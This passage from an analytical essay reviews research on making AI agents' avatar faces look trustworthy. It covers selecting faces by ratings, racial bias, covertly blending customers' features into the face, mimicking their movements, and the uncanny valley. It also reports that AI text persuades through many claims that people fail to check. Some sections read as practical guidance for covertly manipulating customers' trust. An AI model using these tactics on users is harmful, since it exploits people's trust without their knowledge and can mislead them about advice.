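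Reliability depends on how much people agree. In the North American data of Jones and colleagues, two people's trust ratings correlated at only about 0.19. A standard formula uses this correlation to give the reliability for any number of raters. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the chosen face would really be.

| Raters per face | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
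| 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Thirty raters per face are nearly as good as an unlimited number. For 100 faces, that means 3,000 ratings, or about four hours of work at five seconds each. On a smaller budget, testing many faces with few raters each works better than testing a few faces with many raters. A designer who can afford 1,000 ratings would gain about 2.1 standard deviations from 100 faces with ten raters each, but only 1.5 from ten faces with 100 raters each.

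The winning face's score will also overstate how trustworthy it looks. With five raters per face, the highest-rated of 100 faces would appear to be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, when it would really be about 1.8 above. A careful designer would have new people rate the finalists before relying on the score.

If the average ratings of different faces have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the introduction's example, an operator who had 30 people rate each of 100 generated faces and chose the best would get a face about 1.2 points above the average generated face. That is more than the 0.67-point difference between the average diffusion face and the average photograph, so the operator would gain more from careful selection than from using a generated face instead of a photograph.

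An operator could gain just as much by selecting from photographs of 100 actors, if the actors' faces vary as much. Generating faces mainly makes the selection faster and cheaper, since a designer can produce another hundred in an afternoon without paying anyone for their likeness.

A higher rating does not guarantee a similar gain in sales. An increase of 2.3 standard deviations would add about 7 units out of 100 at the rate estimated from the first trust game of Rezlescu and colleagues, in which participants had only the face to judge by. Later increases in trustworthiness may also matter less than the first, since people distinguish less well between faces that already look trustworthy. An operator could use ratings to narrow 100 faces to two, then compare sales with each face in live conversations.

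### Differences by race and country

A designer who keeps the highest-rated face may discriminate by race. Alvero and colleagues scored their generated faces with software trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. For every one of the 27 generators, white faces scored higher than Black or Nigerian ones on both main measures. The software might itself favour white faces, but the gap between white and Black faces was much smaller when it scored photographs of real people, so the generators had widened the gap.

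Human raters can add their own bias. Ivory and Nightingale cite research showing that people tend to rate faces of their own race as more trustworthy. If most of a bank's raters are white, choosing the face with the highest average rating could give the bank a white avatar even when its Black customers would prefer another. The bank could avoid this by selecting within each group and reporting each customer group's results separately.

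The face that people in one country rate most trustworthy may look less trustworthy to people in another. For example, if two countries' average ratings of the same faces correlate at 0.6, a face that scores 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in the first country should, on average, score only about 1.4 above it in the second.

In *Cultural and Visual Determinants of Avatar-Based Impression* (Zhang, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025), 144 people in China and 144 in Japan rated 24 generated faces, each shown as the presenter of an emergency evacuation plan. Japanese participants rated the avatars as more trustworthy overall than Chinese participants did. Faces with large, wide eyes received good ratings in both countries. A narrow, smiling mouth was associated with higher trust among Chinese participants, but the researchers describe its effect among Japanese participants as weaker or absent.

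Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt avatars to each culture, but their results support this less clearly for trustworthiness than for the other impressions they measured. The difference between Chinese and Japanese ratings varied significantly from face to face for how relaxing an avatar looked and how suitable it seemed for an emergency, but not for trustworthiness. So a face that looks trustworthy in China probably does well in Japan too, even if Japanese raters give higher scores overall.

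Those avatars were still and silent. In *Cross-Cultural Impressions and Cue Weighting of Avatars for Emergency Announcements* (Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), 40 people from each country watched four avatars speak safety instructions and then rated them. This time the clearest difference was in authority, which Chinese participants rated higher. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the countries (p = 0.056) or among the four avatars. With so few avatars, none of them designed to look especially trustworthy or untrustworthy, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the face. The avatars' voices and instructions may also have mattered more to participants than their features.

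## Faces adapted to the individual viewer

An operator that picks the face with the highest average rating ignores most of what any one customer likes. Raters agree so little that roughly four-fifths of the variation in one person's trust ratings comes from personal taste and inconsistency. Software redraws the agent's face in each conversation, so an operator could show every customer a different one.

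A company could blend the customer's own features into the agent's face, or make the agent look like somebody the customer knows. It could also use one face for everyone and have it copy each customer's expressions and head movements as they talk. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly with still photographs or in virtual reality, and some of the early successes have been hard to repeat.

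### Resemblance to the viewer

In 2002 the psychologist Lisa DeBruine had students play a trust game with partners whose pictures she had altered, some of them to include features of the student's own face. McMaster University's *Facing the truth* reports that students trusted partners who shared their features more than two-thirds of the time, and unfamiliar partners only half the time. Another 24 students saw the same pictures, none of which contained their own features, and showed no such preference, so the blended faces did not look more trustworthy in themselves. DeBruine also tried blends with celebrities such as Ben Affleck, to check whether players trust any face that seems familiar, and found that only resemblance to the player increased trust.

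Most things that make a face look trustworthy also make it look better in other ways, but resemblance to the viewer seems to be an exception. In a 2005 experiment, DeBruine asked students to choose faces for trustworthiness, for a long-term relationship and for a short-term one, such as a one-night stand. The University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy* reports that students were most averse to faces resembling their own when choosing a short-term partner. None had realised that the pictures contained their own features. The results fit the idea that people treat resemblance as a sign of kinship, since they tend to trust relatives and avoid them as sexual partners.

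There are more ordinary explanations for why people trust a face like their own. *Startling similarity*, a study of how people process emotional faces that resemble their own, notes that people tend to think well of anything connected with themselves and come to like what they have often seen. It also cites evidence of the reverse effect, in which people see more of themselves in someone who has behaved in a trustworthy way.

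*Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* (Giang, Bell and Buchner, 2012) found no effect of facial resemblance on trust. The researchers made blends from 40% of a student's face and 60% of a stranger's, similar to the proportions in earlier studies. Independent raters thought the students and their blends looked more closely related than real parents and children did, so the resemblance was strong enough to see. In the main experiment, 58 students decided how much to invest in joint ventures with partners who might cheat them. They did not invest more with partners who resembled them, like those partners more, or show a greater tendency to remember them as honest. Earlier research using the same game had detected an effect of smiling.

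Giang and colleagues suspect that DeBruine's usual method exaggerates the importance of resemblance. In most of her studies of trustworthiness, participants have to choose between side-by-side versions of one face that differ only in whose features are mixed in, so even a slight preference can decide the answer. Giang's participants saw one partner at a time, and the partners differed in many other ways, which is closer to what a bank's customer would experience. The study could have missed a small effect of resemblance, but its results make a large one unlikely.

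An operator would also give something up by blending. In the coordinates of a face model, a blend is a weighted average:

f' = (1 − b)f + bv

Here f is the agent's original face, v is the viewer's face and b is the viewer's share of the blend. Suppose the operator starts with the best of 100 generated faces, which rates about 2.3 standard deviations above average for trustworthiness, and the customer's own face is average. If ratings rise evenly along the trait direction, other people would rate a blend with b = 0.4 only 0.6 × 2.3 = 1.4 standard deviations above average. The resemblance would have to raise the customer's own rating of the blend by 0.9 standard deviations to make up the difference. A smaller share lowers the rating less but also produces a weaker resemblance.

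### Candidates blended with the voter

The best-known attempt to persuade people with faces resembling their own concerned elections. In three studies over three years, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues blended photographs of politicians with the faces of more than 1,000 American voters, without the voters' knowledge (*Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, 2008).

One study used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, rivals for governor of Florida whom voters outside the state hardly knew. Voters preferred the candidate whose photo had some of their own face blended into it. Another study used George W. Bush and John Kerry. Strong partisans did not change their preferences, but weak partisans and independents leaned towards the candidate who resembled them. A third study used possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election, some famous and some obscure. Party and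 policy mattered much more than resemblance, which helped only the unfamiliar candidates.

Bailenson and colleagues conclude that voters decide partly on facial similarity even in high-profile elections. Giang and colleagues consider the same results weak support for this, because only one experiment found an effect among voters in general, while the others found it in particular groups or for particular candidates. *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, a commentary on the political science site Good Authority, also interprets the findings as showing that appearance has limited influence.

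The sceptics are right that researchers who look at enough subgroups will find one that responds, but these particular subgroups are plausible. Lenz and Lawson also found that candidates' faces matter most to people who know little about politics, and a voter with firm views on Bush has little reason to rely on his face. A newly launched AI agent is more like an unfamiliar candidate than a president, so its operator should expect any benefit from resemblance to be greatest at the start and to shrink as customers learn how good its advice is.

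### Resemblance to someone the viewer knows

Verosky and Todorov found that people judge a new face partly by the familiar one it resembles. Such a resemblance can also affect whom they trust with money. The Swaddle's *How We Decide Who Has an ‘Honest Face’* describes an experiment in which participants played a money game with three people and learned which of them they could trust. They then chose partners for another game from pictures of strangers, which the researchers had blended to varying degrees with the faces of the original players. The more a stranger looked like the trustworthy player, the more often participants chose that stranger, although they were not aware of the resemblance. They also avoided strangers who looked like the untrustworthy player. An operator who models an agent's face on someone the customer knows would therefore need to know whether the customer trusts that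 person.

An agent that closely resembles someone the viewer knows may gain more trust than one with only a slight resemblance. In *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents*, Yang, Guo and Mousas (2026) built two AI agents for virtual reality with identical knowledge of game development. One looked and sounded like a professor the participants knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable, according to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*.

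This is one of the few experiments with a talking agent that held the information constant, so the difference in trust must come from how the agent looked and sounded. It is less clear that familiarity was the cause. The professor teaches game development, so students had good reason to expect that someone with his face and voice would know the subject. A likeness of a classmate would have been just as familiar without suggesting expertise. The face and voice also changed together, so either could account for most of the difference. Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, expects similar effects in healthcare and finance, but the experiment measured opinions of a tutor and did not test whether people would follow an agent's financial advice.

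An operator needs only a camera or a profile picture to copy a customer's own features. Imitating a trusted friend or relative is harder, because the operator must know who that person is and have a picture of them. A social network often has both, but a bank seldom does.

### Agents that copy the viewer's movements

In conversation, people unconsciously copy each other's posture, gestures and expressions. Psychologists call this mimicry, and many believe it makes people like each other more. An avatar can do it automatically if a camera or headset tracks the user.

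In *Digital chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had an artificial agent present an argument to students in virtual reality. The agent copied some students' head movements after a four-second delay, and replayed another participant's movements to the rest. The students it copied found it more persuasive and rated it more favourably. *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), a news report on the experiment, adds that the copied students kept the agent in view, whereas some of the others turned away from it. All of them knew they were listening to a machine, but most did not notice the copying. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggested that people could use digital mimicry to manipulate and persuade.

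Later experiments have found weaker evidence that mimicry increases trust or rapport. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) had people and an avatar take turns describing photographs. In the first experiment, 50 people felt slightly more rapport with an avatar that copied their head and upper body movements (0.69 against 0.63 on a scale up to 1), but did not trust it significantly more. Hale and Hamilton then registered a plan for a second experiment, with 40 people, to test the effect on rapport again, and did not find it. The results were 3.7 times as likely if mimicry had no effect on rapport as if it had one.

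In the second experiment, participants gave slightly higher trust ratings to avatars that copied them (0.69 against 0.66), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. When finding their way through a virtual maze, they followed an avatar's advice about 63% of the time whether or not it had copied them.

Hale and Hamilton describe the wider research on virtual mimicry as mixed. Verberne and colleagues used Bailenson and Yee's method with two avatars and found that mimicry increased liking and trust for one but not the other. These findings do not directly refute the 2005 result, because describing photographs is different from listening to an argument. But an effect that varies between avatars would be an unreliable way to sell products.

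Mimicry can also fail because people notice it. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed when the avatar copied them after one second, compared with one of 26 when it waited three seconds. In the second experiment, 8 of 48 noticed with a three-second delay. Hale and Hamilton excluded these people from the results. A company cannot exclude customers who notice that its adviser is copying them, so its average gain would probably be smaller than the published gain.

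Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, found that people were more likely to notice that an agent was copying them when it moved like their reflection in a mirror than when it turned to its own left as they turned to theirs. However, this less noticeable "anatomical" mimicry may backfire. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* reports that it had negative social consequences in an experiment where a virtual character asked people about groceries.

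These older agents followed a script, whereas a language model can respond to what people tell it. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested copying in live conversations with an AI. Twenty people each had four short talks with a virtual counsellor about personal questions. In two of the talks, the counsellor copied their smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching after two to four seconds. The researchers also varied the counsellor's wording. The "attuned" version acknowledged people's feelings and referred to details they had mentioned, while the neutral version was polite and businesslike. The table shows people's ratings of the counsellor's empathy, totalled over 12 traits.

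| Wording | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Attuned | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Attuned wording raised the score by 6.9 points on average. Copying raised it by 2.8, which Gomez and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. With only twenty participants, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The counsellor also had nothing to copy when someone sat still with a blank face. Copying had a nearly significant effect on how human the counsellor seemed. Several participants complained that the counsellor started talking while they were pausing to think.

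### Rosenberg's adaptive avatars

Rosenberg imagines an "intellimorphic avatar", an AI agent that combines all these methods. It would choose its gender, hair, clothes, accent and mannerisms to make a particular user as receptive as possible. It would also add hints of the user's features, a tactic he calls "familial mirroring" and wants governments to outlaw. It would start from a profile of the user's interests, politics and past reactions, then adjust its approach as it tracked the user's expressions, eye movements and pupils.

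He compares this with a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to reach a target. In his version, the user takes the place of the room and a sponsor sets the target. The user cannot read the agent in return, because its expressions are not signs of any feeling. An operator could also show one user a series of apparently unrelated characters that all draw on the same record of what has worked before.

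Some of the technology for adapting a face to its viewer already exists. Rosenberg points out that AI models can assess a person's emotional state from video, and Citi Sky already does something similar with its clients. Citi has described this as a way to respond to the client, which is different from redesigning the avatar's face. Gomez and colleagues built a counsellor that copies expressions live using a commercial headset, a ready-made avatar and a small language model, which shows that such copying no longer requires a specialised laboratory.

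Rosenberg is too confident about how well the methods work. He writes that adding a small fraction of a person's own features to an agent's face can significantly increase trust, and that mirroring builds rapport, but he doesn't mention that some studies failed to find these effects. The complete system is a forecast, which he illustrates with *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film in which a husband, wife and son in a restaurant each see a different waiter, and with an invented scene in which a simulated couple in a coffee house praise their new car within earshot of a buyer. Neither is evidence that an agent that keeps adjusting its face persuades people better than one with a single, well-chosen face.

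An operator would also learn slowly from an individual customer. A thermostat can take a temperature reading whenever it needs one, but a customer rarely buys a fund. Suppose one face would persuade a certain customer 20% of the time and another 40%, roughly the gap DeBruine found in her trust game. By the standard formula, the operator would need about 80 conversations with each face for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about three years at one conversation a week.

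An operator could get around this by pooling customers with similar profiles, but it would then choose a face for a group. It could also use facial expressions as feedback, since a camera can record many reactions in a single conversation. The agent would then learn which face makes a customer smile, but the operator would still have to check across many customers whether the faces that produce smiles also produce sales.

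## Whether the uncanny valley protects people from persuasive avatars

The uncanny valley, the unease people can feel when a figure looks almost human, may not protect them much from persuasive avatars. Experiments confirm that some near-human faces cause this unease, which could make people distrust an avatar however kind its features look. But in studies of avatars, realistic ones have generally earned more trust than cartoon-like ones, and eerie ones have persuaded people about as well as others. A designer can also avoid this unease by making the face less realistic.

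### Mori's curve

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the idea in 1970, in an essay that attracted almost no attention for years. The English name first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), an interview with Mori. In the essay, published in an authorised English translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), Mori plotted affinity, roughly a feeling of warmth and connection, against human likeness.

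The curve starts near zero with industrial robots, which few people feel anything for. It climbs as figures become more humanlike, with toy robots halfway up the first hill, and then drops sharply. Mori put a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom, where affinity is negative. Someone who shakes it, thinking it is real, is startled by its cold, limp grip. The curve then rises to a second, higher peak, where he put healthy people.

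Mori thought that movement makes appealing robots more appealing and eerie ones eerier. A factory robot becomes more appealing when its gripper moves like a human hand, while a prosthetic hand becomes eerier when its fingers start to close. He also described a robot with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka. When it smiled at half the intended speed, it looked creepy instead of happy. If Mori was right about movement, a talking avatar risks looking eerier than a still portrait.

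Mori based the curve on examples, not measurements, and some are misleading. He put corpses in the valley, but as Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) point out in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, corpses are horrifying for reasons other than looking almost human. Toy robots, on the first hill, may be appealing because their designers made them attractive. Part of the curve could therefore appear even if human likeness had no effect.

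### Why some near-human faces cause unease

One explanation for the unease is perceptual mismatch, where features do not belong together, such as lifelike skin around oversized eyes. Another is that people struggle to tell whether the figure is human or artificial. A third is that a human appearance leads people to expect human behaviour, and they recoil when the figure behaves differently. These explanations overlap, and Mori's handshake example fits all three.

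Kätsyri and colleagues found good support for the perceptual mismatch explanation, but too few studies to judge the one based on how people tell human from artificial. They found no consistent support for the simple claim that any figure becomes unsettling when it looks human enough, or for Mori's claim about movement. They concluded that the valley exists only under specific conditions.

In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested nine types of theory in one experiment. They had 136 people rate still pictures of people, cats, houses and other things for eeriness and coldness. Some of the faces had their eyes and mouths turned upside down, which looks grotesque on an upright face, and others had distorted proportions.

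Two theories did best, each predicting eight of the nine significant effects. One concerned configural processing, the way people perceive the arrangement of a face's features as a whole. The other attributed unease to unusual features and predicted that they would be more disturbing the more human the figure looked. Perceptual mismatch predicted six effects, and uncertainty about what kind of thing the picture showed predicted three. Diel and MacDorman warn that these scores depend partly on which predictions they chose to test. They did not test violated expectations as an explanation for unease. Still pictures would test it poorly because many expectations concern movement and behaviour.

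The largest overview is *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, in which Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) combined 72 studies. The average effect was large, with a Hedges' g of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). Hedges' g is a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. Faces with distorted features or proportions produced the largest effect, at 1.46. Replacing features with those of a face that differed in realism or human likeness had no significant effect, nor did pairing a face with a mismatched voice.

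Much of the apparent contradiction with Kätsyri and colleagues comes from how the two reviews sorted the evidence. Kätsyri and colleagues included unusual features under perceptual mismatch, whereas Diel and colleagues counted distorted faces separately. Both reviews suggest that unease depends on something specific being wrong with a face, and that looking almost human is not enough to cause it.

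The average effect of 1.01 probably overstates how uneasy a typical avatar makes people. Effects in the least precise quarter of the results were more than twice as large as in the rest. Diel and colleagues also excluded 26 otherwise eligible studies, mainly ones with non-significant results, because they gave too little information to calculate an effect. In studies that compared existing robots, characters and people using pictures in a standard format, the effect was 0.82 and no longer statistically significant, though only three studies qualified.

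The faces in this research also differ from commercial avatars. Many experimenters distort a face on purpose or blend a robot's face with a person's, and nobody designed the resulting pictures to look good. A bank that commissions an avatar pays people to find and remove such flaws.

### Whether realistic avatars lose trust

Mori suspected that the eerie feeling is part of an instinct for self-preservation. Later researchers have suggested that it could also protect people from AI, because users made uneasy by a near-human avatar would check its claims more carefully. Unease can arise about as fast as an impression of trustworthiness, so it would not necessarily come too late to help. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports unease after an exposure of only a twentieth of a second.

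The uncanny valley protects people only if the avatars that companies use cause unease, the unease reduces trust or compliance, and designers can't easily avoid causing it. The evidence is weak for the first two conditions and even weaker for the third.

In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025) expected cartoon-like avatars to earn more trust than realistic ones. They used HeyGen, a commercial video generator, to make four one-minute videos in which an avatar explained research on treating colour blindness with gene therapy. The script was the same in all four, but the avatar was either a man or a woman, and either realistic, with detailed skin, or more cartoon-like. Each of 491 German adults watched one video and rated the avatar's expertise, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 5.

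| Avatar | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised woman | 3.44 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Realistic woman | 3.83 | 3.81 | 3.78 |
| Stylised man | 3.91 | 3.77 | 3.57 |
| Realistic man | 3.88 | 3.83 | 3.81 |

The realistic avatars scored significantly higher on all three scales, the opposite of what we would expect if the uncanny valley protected people. The effects were small. Realism added about 0.2 points to the ratings for expertise and integrity and about 0.3 to the rating for benevolence. Baake and colleagues report a partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings linked to realism after setting aside the other factors in the analysis, of 0.011 for expertise, 0.026 for integrity and 0.041 for benevolence.

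Much of this advantage came from low ratings of the stylised woman. For the male avatars, realism made almost no difference to ratings of expertise or integrity. Baake and colleagues used only one video for each type of avatar, so people may have disliked something about that video, such as its animation, rather than stylised avatars in general.

The experiment may also have missed the uncanny valley. Viewers rated the realistic avatars only 2.90 out of 5 for realism on average, and the stylised ones 2.07. Baake and colleagues suggest that the realistic avatars may have looked too artificial to be uncanny. The experiment also compared only two levels of realism, and at least three are needed to trace a valley. Still, the avatars came from a commercial generator in early 2024, and viewers trusted the more human-looking ones more.

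*Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a network meta-analysis that compares three levels of realism. This method combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. For example, it can estimate the difference between realistic avatars and cartoons by combining studies that compare realistic avatars with semi-realistic ones and studies that compare semi-realistic avatars with cartoons.

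The analysis covered 13 studies with 2,343 participants. Tao and colleagues classed avatars as high in realism if they had detailed skin and human anatomy, medium if they had human proportions but a stylised or blurred look, and low if they had exaggerated, cartoon-like features. They ranked the three levels using a score that reaches 100% when a level is certain to come first.

| Realism | Trustworthiness (8 studies) | Eeriness (5 studies) |
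|---|---|---|
| High | 96.2% | 44.7% |
| Medium | 29.9% | 74.5% |
| Low | 23.9% | 30.9% |

These scores measure how certain the order is, not how large the differences are. Highly realistic avatars were trusted significantly more than cartoon-like ones, but only barely (p = 0.046), and neither differed significantly from the medium level. Medium-realism avatars ranked eeriest, as Mori predicted, but none of the differences in eeriness was statistically significant. Tao and colleagues describe medium realism as the eeriest level with more confidence than five studies justify.

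If the ranking is right, the uncanny valley offers little protection. Half-realistic avatars are the eeriest, and an operator with modern software can instead make highly realistic ones, which people trust most. Highly realistic avatars were also significantly more attractive than the others, which may partly explain why people trusted them.

People can still trust a realistic avatar less than a human. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation to have a mammogram or start psychotherapy, either from a human professional or from a highly realistic avatar of the same person, labelled as AI. The women found the avatar eerier (η² = 0.092) and less trustworthy (5.08 out of 7, against 5.73 for the human, η² = 0.061). The avatar differed from the human in both label and appearance, so the women may have trusted it less because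 they knew it was artificial, not because its face looked uncanny.

### Whether unease changes what people do

The women in this experiment were about as willing to act on the avatar's advice as on the human's. Their intention to book an appointment, find out more or recommend the service averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the avatar and 4.72 with the human. The reported figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.5 points for the difference (avatar minus human), so the avatar is unlikely to have reduced their intention by much.

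Sartore and Signori suggest that people pay more attention to the message than to its source when their own health is at stake. But they didn't test a low-stakes message for comparison, and they cite research by Wang and colleagues in which AI avatars lowered people's intention to follow cancer screening advice. Intentions also predict behaviour imperfectly, since many people who plan to book an appointment never do.

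Dai and MacDorman (2021) followed people for longer in *Creepy, but Persuasive*. In an online consultation, 441 students played a patient with high blood sugar and chose questions to ask a doctor. The doctor appeared in one of five forms: a video of a real actor, a computer animation of him, the animation with its face replaced by software, the same with eyes enlarged by 50%, or a cartoon. His bedside manner was either good or poor. Participants rated his eeriness from a seven-second clip before the consultation, so his bedside manner could not affect the rating.

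Participants found the three computer-animated versions eerier than the real actor and the cartoon. Yet the doctor's form had no significant effect on how strongly they intended to follow his advice, or on the changes in diet and exercise reported by the 329 people who answered a second survey at least a week later. A kinder bedside manner increased both the intention to follow the advice and physical activity.

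This study is some of the best evidence against the idea that eeriness protects people, because the researchers created real differences in eeriness and then asked people what they had done. However, the follow-up relied on self-reports, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out. None of the participants had come to the consultation with a real diagnosis, and the study could have missed a small effect.

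The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that unease makes people more critical. When the doctor was both eerie and cold, participants thought more about the doctor and less about what he said. A strange face may distract people from the advice when they should be checking it. Because this doctor's manner was also cold, the result does not show how much of the distraction came from his face.

Other research has found a similar gap between impressions and persuasion. Tao and colleagues' review includes an experiment by Stein and Ohler in which a mismatch between an agent's facial proportions and the realism of its voice made the agent less credible and attractive, but no less persuasive. Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis found the uncanny valley across trust measures as a whole, but not in the amount of money people entrusted to a figure in an investment game. The money result came from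 a single paper, so it is only weak evidence that unease doesn't affect how much money people entrust.

de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026) studied immediate choices in *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*. Participants wore a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual figures to a view of the real room, and had three minutes to switch off a flashing, beeping device. Two avatars of the same actor gave them instructions. One was volumetric: a depth camera had recorded the actor, and software displayed the recording as a cloud of coloured points. The other was a modelled 3D character with the actor's recorded facial expressions.

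At three steps, the avatars gave conflicting instructions, such as which cable to remove. Either set would have worked, so participants had no practical reason to prefer one avatar. The 21 participants rated both about equally trustworthy. In the 19 usable recordings, people often switched between the avatars or tried to obey both. They followed only the character 16 times and only the volumetric avatar 12 times. Timing seemed to matter more than looks, since in 65% of cases people followed the instruction they heard first.

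The experiment was too small to show that the avatars were equally persuasive. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's d was about 0.64 or more, which is larger than any effect of realism that Baake and colleagues found. Both avatars were also fairly realistic, and a person trying to silence an alarm has less time to study a face than a customer discussing a pension.

### Where unease may survive

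The experiments with talking avatars used short videos, recorded performances or scripted replies. A live avatar can make mistakes because it has to match its lips to sentences it has just generated, look at the user at the right moments and judge when the user has finished speaking.

Realism makes such errors more noticeable. Diel and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more sensitive to odd proportions in more human-looking faces, and in which exaggerated expressions seemed stranger on more realistic faces. They also cite Schein and Gray, who found the effect especially sensitive to changes in the eyes. An avatar with perfect skin and a fixed stare could therefore be more disturbing than a rougher one with the same stare.

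Baake and colleagues had trouble with lip movement even in short videos. They had to improve the match between voices and pictures after a first round of interviews, and they still thought poor facial expressions made the final avatars seem less authentic. But Diel and colleagues found no significant effect of pairing faces with the wrong kind of voice, and Kätsyri and colleagues found no consistent evidence that movement deepens the uncanny valley. Researchers have therefore not shown that an imperfect moving avatar is much eerier than an imperfect still one.

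Badly timed speech may annoy users more than it unsettles them. Participants in the experiment by Gomez and colleagues complained that the virtual counsellor started talking when they paused to think. Such interruptions could make an adviser seem rude or incompetent without making it uncanny, and a text-to-speech system without a face could interrupt users too.

An avatar's errors are more likely to show in a longer conversation. Suppose its lips slip visibly out of step with its voice in one sentence out of 100. Someone who watches a one-minute video of ten sentences has about a 10% chance of seeing this, while a customer who hears 100 sentences has a 63% chance. But customers may also get used to the avatar and stop noticing. Sartore and Signori call for longer studies to find out whether eeriness fades with familiarity, which matters for any service that people use every week.

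An avatar's manners also affect how eerie it seems. In an earlier experiment by Dai and MacDorman, people found a virtual doctor significantly eerier when he had a poor bedside manner. An operator may therefore be able to offset some of the unease by making the script warmer, which is much easier than changing how the face moves.

Any unease that remains is a poor warning of bad advice, because it depends on the quality of the animation, not the operator's honesty. A cheap avatar could put people off a charity's honest debt adviser, while a fraudster with better software would cause no such unease. As avatars improve, fewer of them will make people uneasy, without the advice becoming any safer.

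### Avoiding the valley with a stylised face

Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, with a moderate likeness to humans, instead of risking the valley to reach the second peak. He gave the example of eyeglasses, which look nothing like eyeballs but can still be charming. He also praised a wooden hand by a carver of Buddhist statues, which has no fingerprints and keeps the colour of the wood, but isn't eerie.

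An avatar designer can do the same by simplifying the skin, flattening the shading and making the proportions plainly those of a drawing. Viewers then have less reason to judge the face by human standards, so small errors in its lips or eyes should matter less. Dai and MacDorman's cartoon doctor avoided the eeriness of the animated versions, and people were about as willing to follow his advice as the real actor's.

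Stylising a face may reduce trust somewhat. Baake and colleagues' stylised avatars scored slightly lower than their realistic ones, and cartoon-like avatars came last in Tao and colleagues' overall ranking. But when Tao and colleagues excluded virtual reality and looked at video and similar media, cartoon-like avatars ranked above moderately realistic ones for trust, though below highly realistic ones. They suggest that people are used to seeing cartoon characters on flat screens, which is where most customers would meet a bank's avatar.

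The best level of stylisation may also depend on the task. According to de Souza Cardoso and colleagues, *Avatar Stylization and Trust* (Canales, Roble and Neff, 2024) found that people making a high-stakes decision often preferred moderately stylised avatars to both highly realistic and caricatured ones. This finding is closer to Mori's advice than to the average results of Tao and colleagues. An operator can test both kinds of avatar on its own customers without settling the disagreement.

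A stylised face can still have the features that make people look trustworthy. In the trust games of Rezlescu and colleagues, participants believed that each face represented a real person, but the faces were obviously computer-made and still affected how much money participants handed over. A designer can therefore get some of the benefit of a trustworthy look by raising a cartoon adviser's eyebrows and turning up its mouth, without making the face realistic enough to seem uncanny.

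## What a face adds when an AI tries to persuade in conversation

AI systems can persuade people through text alone, so a face matters only if it adds to the effect of the words. In an experiment with 576 people, talking avatars changed choices in a simulated shop, while a text chatbot did not. But the avatars had voices as well as faces, and an avatar of a whale was about as effective as one of a woman. Studies of video, pictures and smiling avatars have found smaller effects or none. No published experiment seems to have varied only how trustworthy an AI agent's face looks while people talk with it.

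### What text achieves without a face

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people compete to change strangers' minds about British policies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. In the first two of four studies, the AI moved ratings 13.9 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further, although they had helped choose the policies and prepared in advance.

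The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. In the last study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked with the fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

This advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information the AI provides. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, so a text-only agent can mislead people without showing a face.

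In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, a face that added 1 point would persuade about as much as three more claims. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points, which is a reason for caution about how much tailoring a face would add.

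Information matters less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points in another. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue worked best for changing attitudes but worst for collecting signatures. A face could therefore improve people's opinion of a product without raising sales, or the reverse, so researchers have to measure both.

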